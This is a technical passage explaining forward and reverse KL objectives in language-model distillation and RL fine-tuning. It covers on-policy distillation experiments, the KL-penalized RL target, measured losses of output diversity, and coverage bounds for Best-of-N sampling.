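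The experiments support a modified version of on-policy distillation more than the usual one. In the modified version, the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling. In the first experiment, a small transformer had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and everything after its first error was random. The student learned nothing from imitating recordings, or from standard on-policy distillation in either direction of the objective, even after more than a million interactions. With the modified method, it reached perfect accuracy in both directions. The standard method probably failed because a student that samples soon makes an error, after which this expert's output is useless.

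In the second experiment, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million to solve school mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling, the teacher got 59.89% right, and all the on-policy methods beat imitation by a wide margin. The researchers then made the teacher's distribution so flat that the teacher got nothing right. Only the student trained using the modified method with reverse KL still learned to solve some of the problems.

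### Errors that the student inherits

Reverse KL trains a student to avoid outputs to which its teacher assigns low probability, but these may not be the impossible ones. If the teacher hasn't learned a person's birthday, a student that copies its guesses will nearly always give a false date, whether the developer chose forward or reverse KL.

Teachers also give high probability to some text that nobody would write, and a student that trains on its own text can learn to produce it. Without extra safeguards, Gu and colleagues' students quickly learned to produce repeated phrases, very short answers or meaningless strings that had high probability under the teacher, so the reverse KL went down while the answers got worse. The researchers fixed this by mixing the teacher's predictions into the sampling distribution and correcting for length. Removing the length correction lowered a score for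 overlap with reference answers from 24.6 to 14.7, and removing the mixing lowered it to 20.4.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can correct errors that distillation would copy, because the reward need not come from a model's probabilities. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. If b is the base model's distribution, R(y) is the reward for output y and β is the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

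J = Σ_y q(y) R(y) − β KL(q‖b)

This is also a reverse KL in disguise. Define a target distribution that reweights the base model by reward:

G(y) = b(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting G into the definition of reverse KL gives

J = β log Z − β KL(q‖G)

Since Z doesn't depend on q, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(q‖G). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* relates this to Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Here, a program can compute the target G, up to the constant Z, for anything the model writes, because it can compute both the base model's probability and the reward.

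Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the base model is right 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Each correct answer's weight rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so wrong answers get only 0.04% of the target's probability. Reward can therefore remove nearly all the off-support mass that pretraining left, provided that off-support outputs receive lower reward than correct ones.

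The correct answers keep the proportions they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was 15 times as probable as another, it is still 15 times as probable in the target. Unequal rewards can concentrate the target much more. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

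### How much diversity reinforcement learning removes

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. They tried several penalty strengths and starting points. In all but one run with ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

The target can't fully explain this, because it keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, training must have made 2 rarer than it is in the target, plausibly because the model learns only from answers it samples. Once an answer becomes rare, it seldom gets a reward. When the rewards were changed so that the target gave both answers equal probability, the model kept producing both in many runs.

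On open-ended chat, the loss of diversity depended on how it was measured. The table compares the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, with versions trained by two standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Measure | Base model | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 |
| Variety of word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
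| Average number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

The trained models used more varied wording to express less varied meanings. A measure based on word sequences, like the one in *MiniLLM*, would have suggested that diversity had increased. The differences in the last row are within the margin of error.

The penalty itself counteracts the loss of diversity. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing expected reward causes this loss, since a model that repeats one best answer scores as well as one that varies among several. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity declined throughout training without a penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

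Evidence conflicts on whether a forward-KL or reverse-KL penalty works better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k fell with a reverse-KL penalty or no penalty. On problems unlike those in training, models with a reverse-KL penalty solved only about 85% of those they could solve before. A forward-KL penalty improved both Pass@k and the single-attempt success rate, and the model kept several styles of solution. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

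GX-Chen and colleagues point out that switching the penalty doesn't turn reinforcement learning into forward-KL training. With a forward-KL penalty, the best distribution is βb(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a different target, and training doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. Minimizing the forward KL to G would require samples from G, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable. Some methods approximate such samples by generating many outputs and keeping those with high rewards, then train on them with log loss.

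### Why a broad base model helps later

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If the base model gives a correct solution a probability of one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including it. If the probability is one in a billion, the model will almost never produce it during training. Wagenmaker and colleagues broadened their robots' behavior for this reason.

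Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise for a simpler method, *Best-of-N*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let p now be the distribution of the pretraining data again and q the pretrained model. Their *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y)/q(y) ≥ N, for y drawn from p

The coverage profile is the share of real outputs to which the model gives at most 1/N of their proper probability. A low value is provably both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

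Forward KL is the average of log(p/q) over real data, while the coverage profile measures how often log(p/q) is very large. The two can rank models differently. A model that puts 90% of its probability on impossible outputs but keeps the right proportions among real ones has a forward KL of 2.30 nats. It gives every real output a tenth of its proper probability, so its Cov_100 is zero. A model that gives 5% of real outputs a millionth of their proper probability has a forward KL of only 0.64 nats, but its Cov_100 is 5%. The first model is better for someone who can draw 100 samples and check them, because they can discard impossible outputs but can't recover real outputs that the model almost never produces.

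A low forward KL does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues showed that for N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q) / (log N − 1)

With a forward KL of 1 nat and N = 1,000, at most 17% of real outputs can be this badly covered. The bound becomes useless for long texts, because the KL of a whole text usually grows with its length. In experiments on finding paths through graphs, however, coverage at the end of training didn't get worse as the sequences got longer. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while KL kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't always the best to sample from.

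It is less certain whether coverage determines the results of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues write that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary", and they cite earlier studies in which a model's Best-of-N performance strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning.
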